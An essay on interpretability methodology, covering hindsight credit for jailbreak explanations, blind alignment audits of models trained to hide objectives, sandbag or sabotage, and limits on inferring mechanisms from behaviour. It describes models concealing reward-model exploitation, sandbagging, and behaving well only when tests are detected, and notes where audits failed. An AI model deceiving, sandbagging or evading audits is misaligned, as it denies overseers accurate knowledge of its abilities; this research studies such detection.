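A theory accommodates a result if someone built the theory to fit that result, and predicts a result if nobody used that result to build the theory. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already collected. Most people would call this dishonest, which would be odd if accommodated data supported a theory just as well as predicted data.

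Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference between prediction and accommodation (fitting a theory to known data) to overfitting, in which a theory follows the data so closely that it also fits the noise. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when researchers fail to guard against overfitting.

Researchers who study model internals have many chances to overfit. In a model with 32 layers and 5 template tokens, they can compute a direction at 160 places. If each place had a 5% chance of matching some pattern in the model's behaviour by luck, about eight would match. Arditi and colleagues chose among many candidates but then tested their choice on other prompts, where a lucky match would probably have failed.

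The 2024 account of shallow alignment explains the prefilling attacks that prompted it. Qi and colleagues also used it to predict that deeper safety training would weaken other attacks. That prediction held, which supports the account better than the original attacks do.

Wang and colleagues explained the unexpectedly high separation score in Yoruba only after seeing it, so the score can't count as support for their explanation.

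A paper on mechanisms cites earlier jailbreaks to show that its explanation fits them. A later reader can easily take these citations as evidence that the jailbreaks already pointed to that explanation before the paper was written, which is a much stronger claim.

### Vague remarks that later look like predictions

*HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) named the practice of hypothesising after the results are known, which means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes three forms: inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results, finding one in a later search of the literature, and leaving out hypotheses that the results didn't support.

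Researchers dispute how much harm this does. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, criticises Kerr's list of twelve potential costs. HARKing also involves concealment, but Qi and colleagues were open about starting from known attacks. Hindsight can still inflate the credit given to early evidence when everyone is honest. Someone who searches the 2023 literature for a sentence that matches a 2025 finding will probably find one, and will not see the sentences that don't match.

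Vague early claims are the easiest to match to later findings. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues inferred "surface-level changes" from training. That phrase fits both the wrapper of a few neurons that Jain and colleagues described a month later and the tiny changes across the whole network that Lee and colleagues reported in January 2024. These findings are nearly opposite accounts of where training acts, so researchers could not have used the phrase to predict which one to expect.

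### Guesses that nobody checked

Suppose researchers publish 40 guesses about what happens inside models, and ten of them are right by luck. If later papers mention only those ten, a reader who works backwards from those papers will count ten correct guesses out of ten, when the true rate is one in four.

Many jailbreaks still have no matching study of the model's internals, including the image attacks on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose activations outsiders can't examine. Guesses about how these attacks work haven't yet been confirmed or refuted, and no count of correct and incorrect predictions includes them.

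The eight cases in the table below have the same bias, because each has internal findings to compare with the outputs. The table can show how good the guesses were in these cases, but not the success rate of behavioural guesses in general.

### A test for credit

Four conditions make it harder for hindsight to award credit:

1. Someone wrote the claim down before the internal finding.
2. The claim was specific enough to turn out false.
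3. The behavioural evidence excluded an alternative that was live at the time.
4. The internal finding has held up.

The third condition matters most. If two mechanisms would produce the same transcripts, the transcripts are no reason to prefer either, even if later findings support one of them. Similarly, in negligence law, a court should judge people only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

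| Case | Early claim from outputs | Internal finding | Written down first? | Specific? | Excluded a live alternative? | Has the finding held up? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answers | 2023: a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue | June 2024 (token probabilities) | Yes, but the prefilling success curve came in the same paper as the finding | Partly | No | Mostly | Good credit for where to look, little for the mechanism |
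| Harm registered during compliance | 2023: models can judge whether an answer is harmful | 2025 | The method, but no claim about activations | No | Partly | Mostly, if the attack leaves the request unchanged | Some credit for asking the model, none for prefilling |
| Other languages | 2023: safety training doesn't reach them properly | 2025 | Yes | No | Partly: refusal was not limited to English | Shared direction yes, cause of failure disputed | Little credit |
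| Images | 2024: the image matters more than forgotten training | 2024 to 2026 | Not clearly; some papers contained both kinds of result | Partly | Yes: forgetting as the main cause | Disputed | Credit for rejecting a wrong idea |
| Models that refuse alike | Undated: similar refusals come from one mechanism | 2025 to 2026 | No clear record; the 2026 comparison of training methods had both results in one paper | Yes | No | Number of directions unsettled | Half right, with nobody to credit |
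| Fine-tuning | October 2023: the capability remains | November 2023 to November 2024 | Yes, but only by weeks for the first study, on small models | Yes | Only deletion, which was never likely | Retention yes, account of how training hides it revised | Full credit for an unsurprising claim |
| Backdoors | January 2024: tests without the trigger suggest that training worked | Later in 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | For planted backdoors only | Ordinary tests misled; tests with the trigger did not |
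| Recognised tests | 2025: awareness of tests may explain good results | 2025 to 2026 | No: one system card contained both | Partly | No | Size of the effect disputed | A fair warning without an estimate |

The third condition can be met even if outputs can never settle what happens inside a model. In the image case, researchers used outputs to reject forgetting, which Zong and colleagues had proposed, as the main cause. They needed only a written hypothesis and a comparison that could count against it.

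The fine-tuning claim does best on the other three conditions, but its passes deserve little credit because there was little reason to expect anything else. The claim by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt about agreeable openings does worse in the table but was arguably the more impressive guess, since in 2023 it was far from obvious that so much would depend on how an answer begins.

Hindsight can also deny early evidence credit unfairly, by counting alternative explanations that nobody held at the time. It is easy today to list three mechanisms that would explain prefilling, but harder to say whether anyone believed in the other two in 2023. Zong and colleagues had already published their alternative, so the verdict on images is firmer than the one on prefilling.

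### Forecasts that people wrote down

Forecasts recorded in advance avoid much of the argument over whether a result was predictable. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated requests. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the researchers who discovered this surveyed experts before publishing, and that the experts found the result highly unexpected. Without the survey, many people would probably now say that the result followed from the fine-tuning attacks of 2023.

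The experts' surprise may also have been more reasonable than it first looked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. An unreliable result makes it hard to judge whether a forecast was right, so the fourth condition applies to forecasts too.

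In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured how well people predict the results of AI experiments. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two jailbreaks, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers familiar with the topic judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time.

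The individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The experts' intuitions therefore agreed barely more than chance would produce, so they could not all have been reliable guides to the right answer.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It answered 29 of the same 45 pairs correctly (64.4%), while the experts answered 22 correctly. Guessing would give between 16 and 29 correct answers about 95% of the time, so this comparison is weak evidence that the system beats people. The stronger result is its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where models without the fine-tuning did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small fine-tuned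 models can match or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas.

These studies tested predictions of which method would perform better, not of how a model works inside, and Wen and colleagues describe their 45 pairs as a challenging subset. But the experts had full descriptions of both methods and did no better than chance. It would be surprising if researchers in 2023 could have inferred a mechanism from a set of jailbreaks with much confidence.

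Confidence is also worth recording. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that both experts and models were more often right when they were more confident. The Brier score, a common measure that takes confidence into account, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while 50% scores 0.25 either way. A remark like "safety training is superficial" can't be scored this way because it gives neither a probability nor an event.

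*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) applies the measure to predicting misalignment from a model's training data. Its test set has 426 combinations of a model, a dataset and a kind of misbehaviour, and for each one the forecaster has to say whether fine-tuning will produce that misbehaviour. Both the forecast and the result it is checked against still concern the model's outputs rather than its internals.

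In the 2023 post *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, Mini and Grietzer asked readers to predict what the team would find in a small network trained to reach cheese in a maze. The cheese had always been near the top-right corner during training, so it was unclear what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere. The team had recorded its own predictions to guard against hindsight bias, and promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

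Readers answered separate questions about behaviour and internals. They estimated, for instance, how likely the mouse was to take cheese that lay closer to its path. They also estimated how likely it was that a linear probe about halfway through the network could recover the cheese's position with over 70% accuracy, and that the team would conclude that the network combined two policies, one seeking the cheese and the other the corner. A reader could do well on the questions about behaviour and badly on those about internals.

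Turner and colleagues studied a maze agent, but the method would work for chat models. Half of the forecasters would first see outputs, such as GPT-4's refusal rates in Ukrainian and Zulu, while the other half would see only a description of the model. Both groups would then estimate the probability that removing a direction found using German prompts stops refusals in Thai. If the first group got better Brier scores, the difference would measure how much the behavioural evidence helped before anyone knew the answer.

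## Audits in which the investigators did not know the hidden training

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and a second group tries to identify it. The investigators commit to an answer before they learn how the first group trained the model, so their answer can't benefit from hindsight. Since 2025, several teams have used such audits to compare black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box tools, which read or change its activations. Black-box tools did better in the two broadest comparisons, while white-box tools helped more in two other audits, though the investigators in one of these didn't trust what the white-box tools showed.

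### Why a blind audit is a fairer test

Researchers who look inside a model to explain a known jailbreak have already seen its outputs, so it is hard to tell how much they could have learned from the internal evidence alone. In a blind audit, the organisers can give the same model to several investigators who differ only in their tools. The organisers also know the right answer, because they planted the behaviour.

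A fair comparison also requires giving investigators the same time and hints, and including some harmless models. If every model were dangerous, an investigator could be right every time by calling them all dangerous.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model at Anthropic to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages:

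1. The model learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it on answers generated with a special system prompt.
3. Reinforcement learning taught it to exploit the biases and hide its objective.

The researchers left a few biases out of the later stages of training. A model that also exploits those biases has learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained to perform.

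Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them had its weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. Because the teams that had the weights also had the data, the result can't show which helped more. Searching the data could turn up documents that described the biases outright, which is neither a behavioural test nor a look inside the model.

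Some behavioural tests had the model write text other than the assistant's replies. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and 1.2% of these messages revealed information about the biases. In third-person sampling, the model continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed such information. An investigator would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing text, and would still have to notice it.

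The researchers had also trained the audit's sparse autoencoder on the invented documents that planted the behaviour. This gave it an advantage that an outside auditor's tools wouldn't normally have.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI agents that repeated this audit many times, which human investigators can't do once they know the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had also used the same audit to develop the agents, so these rates may not carry over to other models.

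In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way, and both sampling methods failed almost completely. A standard sparse autoencoder, not trained on the documents, contained a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias. But the researchers knew the objective when they picked this feature from the 20 most active, and in the original Llama model the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. They ran no blind audit, so nobody knows whether an investigator would have understood what the feature meant.

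### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared more tools on simpler targets. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- One gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it.
- One followed an instruction encoded in the prompt without revealing what it said.
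- One answered questions as if it knew the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for and the output of one tool at a time. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also gave better results than reading the conversation alone, but the improvement was smaller, and no method worked well on the secret word.

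White-box tools were at a disadvantage when the auditor asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse to discuss its secret without using it, so its activations during the refusal may contain little trace of it. When the models answered ordinary questions that required the secret, information from their activations helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of information from the models before fine-tuning didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

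An earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues had reported much better white-box results for the secret word. They traced these partly to the narrow training data used to plant the secret, which had biased the model's activations towards it whatever the model was writing about. When they added at least ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, the advantage shrank.

### Fifty-six models with fourteen behaviours

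*AuditBench* covers a wider range of hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only when certain topics come up.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

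The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a classifier counted the audit as a success if any guess was correct. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Additional tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion, with prompts written by the agent | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
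| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Having a second model write many varied prompts made the black-box tools much more effective. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it often did not. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

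How the behaviour was planted mattered just as much. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation, which resembles how it learned from documents. The best version succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Part of the 58.0% may therefore come from models repeating what their training documents said about them.

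The effect of the white-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker concealment training, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. In the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with KTO, no tool of either kind improved on plain conversation with the model by more than 2.1 points.

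The usefulness of white-box tools varied with the hidden behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. Plain conversation exposed this in 1 run of 16, and a sparse autoencoder exposed it in 8 because it pointed the agent towards regulation as a topic. Prefilling with a helper model exposed it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped to find this, but persona sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 runs of 16, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there.

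A white-box tool can do poorly in an audit even when it finds relevant information. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made the audits worse, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads.

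The comparison also favours the black-box tools in one respect, because the helper model could tailor its prompts to the agent's suspicions, whereas the sparse autoencoders and several other white-box tools used activations from 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only when users mention Anthropic may leave little trace in those activations. But the black-box tools did better even though the concealment training had prepared the models against revealing prompts and prefilled answers, and not against white-box tools.

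### Telling harmful models from harmless ones

*AuditBench* contains no harmless models and allows ten guesses, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the organisers gave the investigators five models. Two were sandbagging, which means concealing an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. The others were harmless, though some had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

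The investigators had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could also fine-tune them. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
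| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Their Brier scores work out at 0.63 and 0.45, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate, because winning required giving a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one. Still, after the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

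Yew shows how much investigators' expectations can affect their interpretation of a model's outputs. Apart from added layers that did nothing, it was a copy of the small model the investigators had been given as a trusted reference. They expected a more capable model, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate to them.

The investigators would have reached somewhat better answers in the first phase if they had relied more on linear probes for deception. The probes gave high readings on Cedar across many tests, but they also responded to the harmless habits of other models and failed on Oak. The investigators couldn't establish what the probes were detecting, so they relied mainly on transcripts and prompting, which misled them.

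Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct answer. Retraining had similarly recovered facts that unlearning seemed to have deleted. But Baobab also gained 10 points on a science test, and the investigators continued to suspect it. Once they knew the audit's answers, the researchers tried several other methods, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results are not strong evidence that the investigators could have won by using those methods.

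Behavioural tests did far better on models that had not learned to hide what they had been trained to do. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly without looking at any activations.

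The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was hard to find among thousands of others, many of which showed minor misconduct by the harmless models too. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

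An investigator can succeed in one of these audits without learning anything about the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. In *AuditBench*, "the model flatters its users" is a complete answer, even if the investigator doesn't know how the model produces the flattery. White-box tools can also succeed without explaining a mechanism. For example, the probe for the *Sleeper Agents* models separated triggered prompts from others without showing how the trigger worked. The audits therefore test whether evidence from inside a model helps people find a disposition, not whether outputs can reveal a mechanism.

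In a comment on Marks's *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. Auditors' success rates at finding planted behaviours could rise sharply while their understanding of the models stayed the same.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, as the first draft of the secret-word experiment showed by accident. A disposition that develops over months of varied training could be spread more widely. Planted behaviours can also be harder to find, because organisers may train a model to evade detection more thoroughly than ordinary training would.

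In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An automated system looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts, then edited the prompts to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, a model wrote a faulty function, apparently because the function's parameters had misleading names. If that is the cause, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

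A separate agent predicted whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It read the transcript, and in some conditions could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in audits of fine-tuned models. Here, none of them improved the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone, and the result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

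The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. Their output almost never indicated that one caused the other. Natural behaviour alone can't explain the failure, because the task also changed from finding a behaviour to predicting what would alter it. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and tools that read activations might be more useful for behaviours like concealment. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and checking them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

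## Which conclusions about mechanism behaviour can support

Investigators in the blind audits could name a model's hidden behaviour without knowing how the model produced it. Working out a mechanism from outputs is harder, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Whether such an inference succeeds depends largely on the kind of conclusion drawn. For example, one harmful answer is enough to show that a model can give harmful answers, but a model that has refused a thousand times may still be able to give one.

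### Machines that give the same answers

In 1956, Edward F. Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states, in which each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. He proved that no finite series of inputs and outputs is enough to identify a completely unknown machine of this kind.

Suppose a machine has one button and one light, and the light stays off for 1,000 presses. The light may never come on, or the machine may count presses and switch the light on at the 1,001st. Another thousand presses would rule out that mechanism, but not one that switches the light on at the 5,000th press.

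The presses can settle the question if we also know something about the inside. If the machine has at most 1,000 states, the first 1,000 presses are enough, because by then it has passed through every state it can reach. A chat model is also finite, but it accepts far too many prompts for anyone to try them all.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) similarly argues that a safety test can't distinguish between two accounts of a model if both give the same probabilities for everything a tester can observe. One account might be that the model is safe, and the other that it detects tests and behaves well only during them. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacked the signal.

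Rewording the prompt exposed that model, so a different behavioural test can succeed where the first one failed. Under the theorem's assumptions about what models can do, no finite test rules out every rival explanation, but the theorem doesn't establish how plausible the remaining ones are.

### Networks that agree on every input

Moore's argument concerns machines that differ on some input nobody has tried, but other systems give the same outputs on every input and still differ inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one that passes signals along a chain. At the moment the researchers read the output, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the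 right network after about 17 trials.

He and colleagues designed those networks to match, but training can also produce different solutions to the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition that wraps around, as on a clock where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. They described two algorithms that the networks learned.

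- The Clock algorithm places each number on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result.
- The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and finds which slice of the circle contains the average.

Each algorithm gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. In the simplest version with 12 numbers, the scores for adding *a* and *b* and getting *c* are

Clock: cos[2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/12]

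Pizza: |cos[π(*a* − *b*)/12]| · cos[2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/12]

The extra factor in the Pizza score changes how high the score is but doesn't depend on *c*, so both algorithms give the same answer unless the factor is 0.

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, which belongs to no slice. The trained networks made up for these weak spots by using several circles with different spacings.

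The scores revealed the difference, which the answers alone would not have done. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the scores were of the distance between *a* and *b*. One network scored 0.17, as the Pizza algorithm implies, and the other 0.85. This output-distribution evidence was useful because the researchers had two candidate algorithms and had worked out what pattern each would produce. They also used evidence from inside the networks.

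### When more varied inputs help

A new input can help decide between two mechanisms only if they would produce different outputs for it. In the letter-counting experiment by Jain and colleagues, no number of strings with exactly one more "b" than "a" could have distinguished real counting from the shortcut, but a single string without that pattern could.

Jailbreak researchers rarely had candidate mechanisms this precise. For example, almost any pattern of refusal rates is compatible with both a separate refusal mechanism for each language and a single shared one. Testing 50 more languages would have shown more fully where GPT-4 fails, but would not have favoured either explanation.

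Differences in behaviour between models reveal more about mechanism than similarities do. If two models answer the same prompts differently, by more than random sampling would explain, something inside them must differ. But giving the same answers doesn't show that two models work the same way inside. In one study, He and colleagues trained 30 small networks that all reached perfect accuracy on the same task. They then searched each network for the smallest set of units that carried the answer. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from another input made the network give that input's answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

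Three chat models from one family named the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. But the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer had two heads in the model with 1.5 billion weights and three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions.

This is why uniform refusals were weak evidence for a single mechanism, while different patterns of failure correctly showed that training methods had changed models in different ways. It also helps explain the contrast between the fine-tuning attacks and unlearning. One clear success in an attack was enough to show that a model could still do something. A model's failure to answer questions after unlearning was used to support the claim that it had no way left to reach the knowledge, which would require ruling out every possible way.

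### What an observation is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a model complies after prefilling because of either an action failure or a recognition failure. The two seem equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1. The probabilities below are invented.

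| Observation | Probability if action failure | Probability if recognition failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling succeeds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Asked afterwards, the model calls its answer harmful | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Asked afterwards, the model calls its answer harmless | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 |

Prefilling succeeds equally often either way, so each success multiplies the odds by 1. After 500 successes they are still 1 to 1.

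If the model then calls one answer harmful, the odds of an action failure become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three such answers to unrelated requests give odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. If the model instead calls its first answer harmless, the odds become 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

He and colleagues prove a general limit on how quickly evidence of this kind can add up. To keep the chance of a false claim below α, an experiment that is sure to reach a true claim needs on average at least

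ln(1/α) / *D*

trials, where *D* is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per trial, measured against the rival that is hardest to rule out. In the example, if the true cause is an action failure, asking the model gives

*D* = 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln(1/7) ≈ 0.79

With α = 0.05, the limit is 3.0/0.79, or about four questions. For prefilling, *D* is 0 and no number of trials is enough.

The 0.3 is the weak point, because a model that had stopped representing the harm might represent it again when the question makes it reread its answer. If it would then call the answer harmful with probability 0.8, *D* drops to 0.037 and the limit rises to about 82 questions. At 0.9, the question is as uninformative as prefilling. Gemma called nearly all of its prefilled answers harmful in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but how much this favours an action failure depends on this probability, which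 nobody has measured.

### Experiments that change only one thing

Behavioural studies differ in how much they vary at once. Two companies' models differ in training data, size, training method and much else. Translating a request into Zulu keeps the model the same but changes every word, the number of tokens and how familiar the text is to the model. If the model stops refusing, any of these changes could be the reason.

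Other behavioural experiments more closely resemble interventions on activations. They keep the weights and the wording of the request fixed and change one part of the surrounding text.

| Experiment | What it can isolate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the first words of the answer | The effect of the opening on what follows | Whether the model stops representing the harm or only stops acting on it |
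| Removing the template tokens after the request | How much refusal depends on those tokens | Whether they carry a refusal signal or only mark where the answer begins |
| Adding a blank image | The effect of having an image, apart from what it shows | Whether the image affects recognition or action |

Each experiment also needs its own control. Forcing "Sure, here is" puts the model about four tokens into its answer and also makes that answer begin with an agreement to help. Forcing a neutral opening of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the agreement. Removing the template may disrupt the model's tracking of whose turn it is. Testing a harmless request without the template would help to detect this.

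Researchers can conclude more from these results if they know how the model is built. Prefilling and removing the template tokens after a request both change only what follows the request, so they leave the activations at its own tokens unchanged. An image usually comes before the text and can alter the activations at every word of the request, so a blank image might erase an early sign of harm. Researchers could not learn this from the outputs, which show only that the model complied in all three cases.

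An experimenter who changes a model's input and observes only its output can show that the input affects the output, but not how the model produces that effect.

### Mechanistic findings can be ambiguous too

So far, this comparison has treated internal findings as the right answers against which to mark behavioural guesses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation lead to only one. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps produce XOR, for example:

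- (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)
- (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search it exhaustively for circuits, parts that compute the function by themselves. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total.

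They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The circuit standard compares outputs, though for just part of the network, so it isn't surprising that it leaves many candidates. The second result is more worrying because it came from interventions, which are usually the best evidence available.

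An XOR network has only two inputs, so many explanations can agree by coincidence. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several functions at once, up to about four. But larger networks had more explanations, and the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

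Evidence from language models is mixed on whether a behaviour identifies a single mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models, and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 2.8 billion weights in which individual components changed during training but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

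A question about mechanism can have a single answer if it is narrow enough. In five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, He et al. searched all 144 attention heads for the smallest set that carried the answer to a grammar task. In each version, no single head passed their 90% threshold, and exactly one pair did.

Small samples also cause errors. When He and colleagues judged circuits from 100 prompts, a common sample size, they accepted false claims 38% of the time if the claims were off by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted such claims 16% of the time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits also changes with the choice among defensible methods.

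The Clock and the Pizza may not be two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the first-layer activations formed almost the same disc in both. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the two designs learn the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had also described both networks as using one general method, despite their low-level differences. The scores that Zhong and colleagues measured differed between the networks, so part of the dispute is about how different two computations must be to count as two algorithms.

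### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Internal evidence can also mislead because, as Belinkov stressed, a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model records whether a request is harmful in two places, *h*₁ and *h*₂, which both equal 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The next layer uses only *h*₁, and the model refuses if *h*₁ is above 0.5. A probe on *h*₂ would classify every request correctly, even though setting *h*₂ to 0 wouldn't change whether the model refuses.

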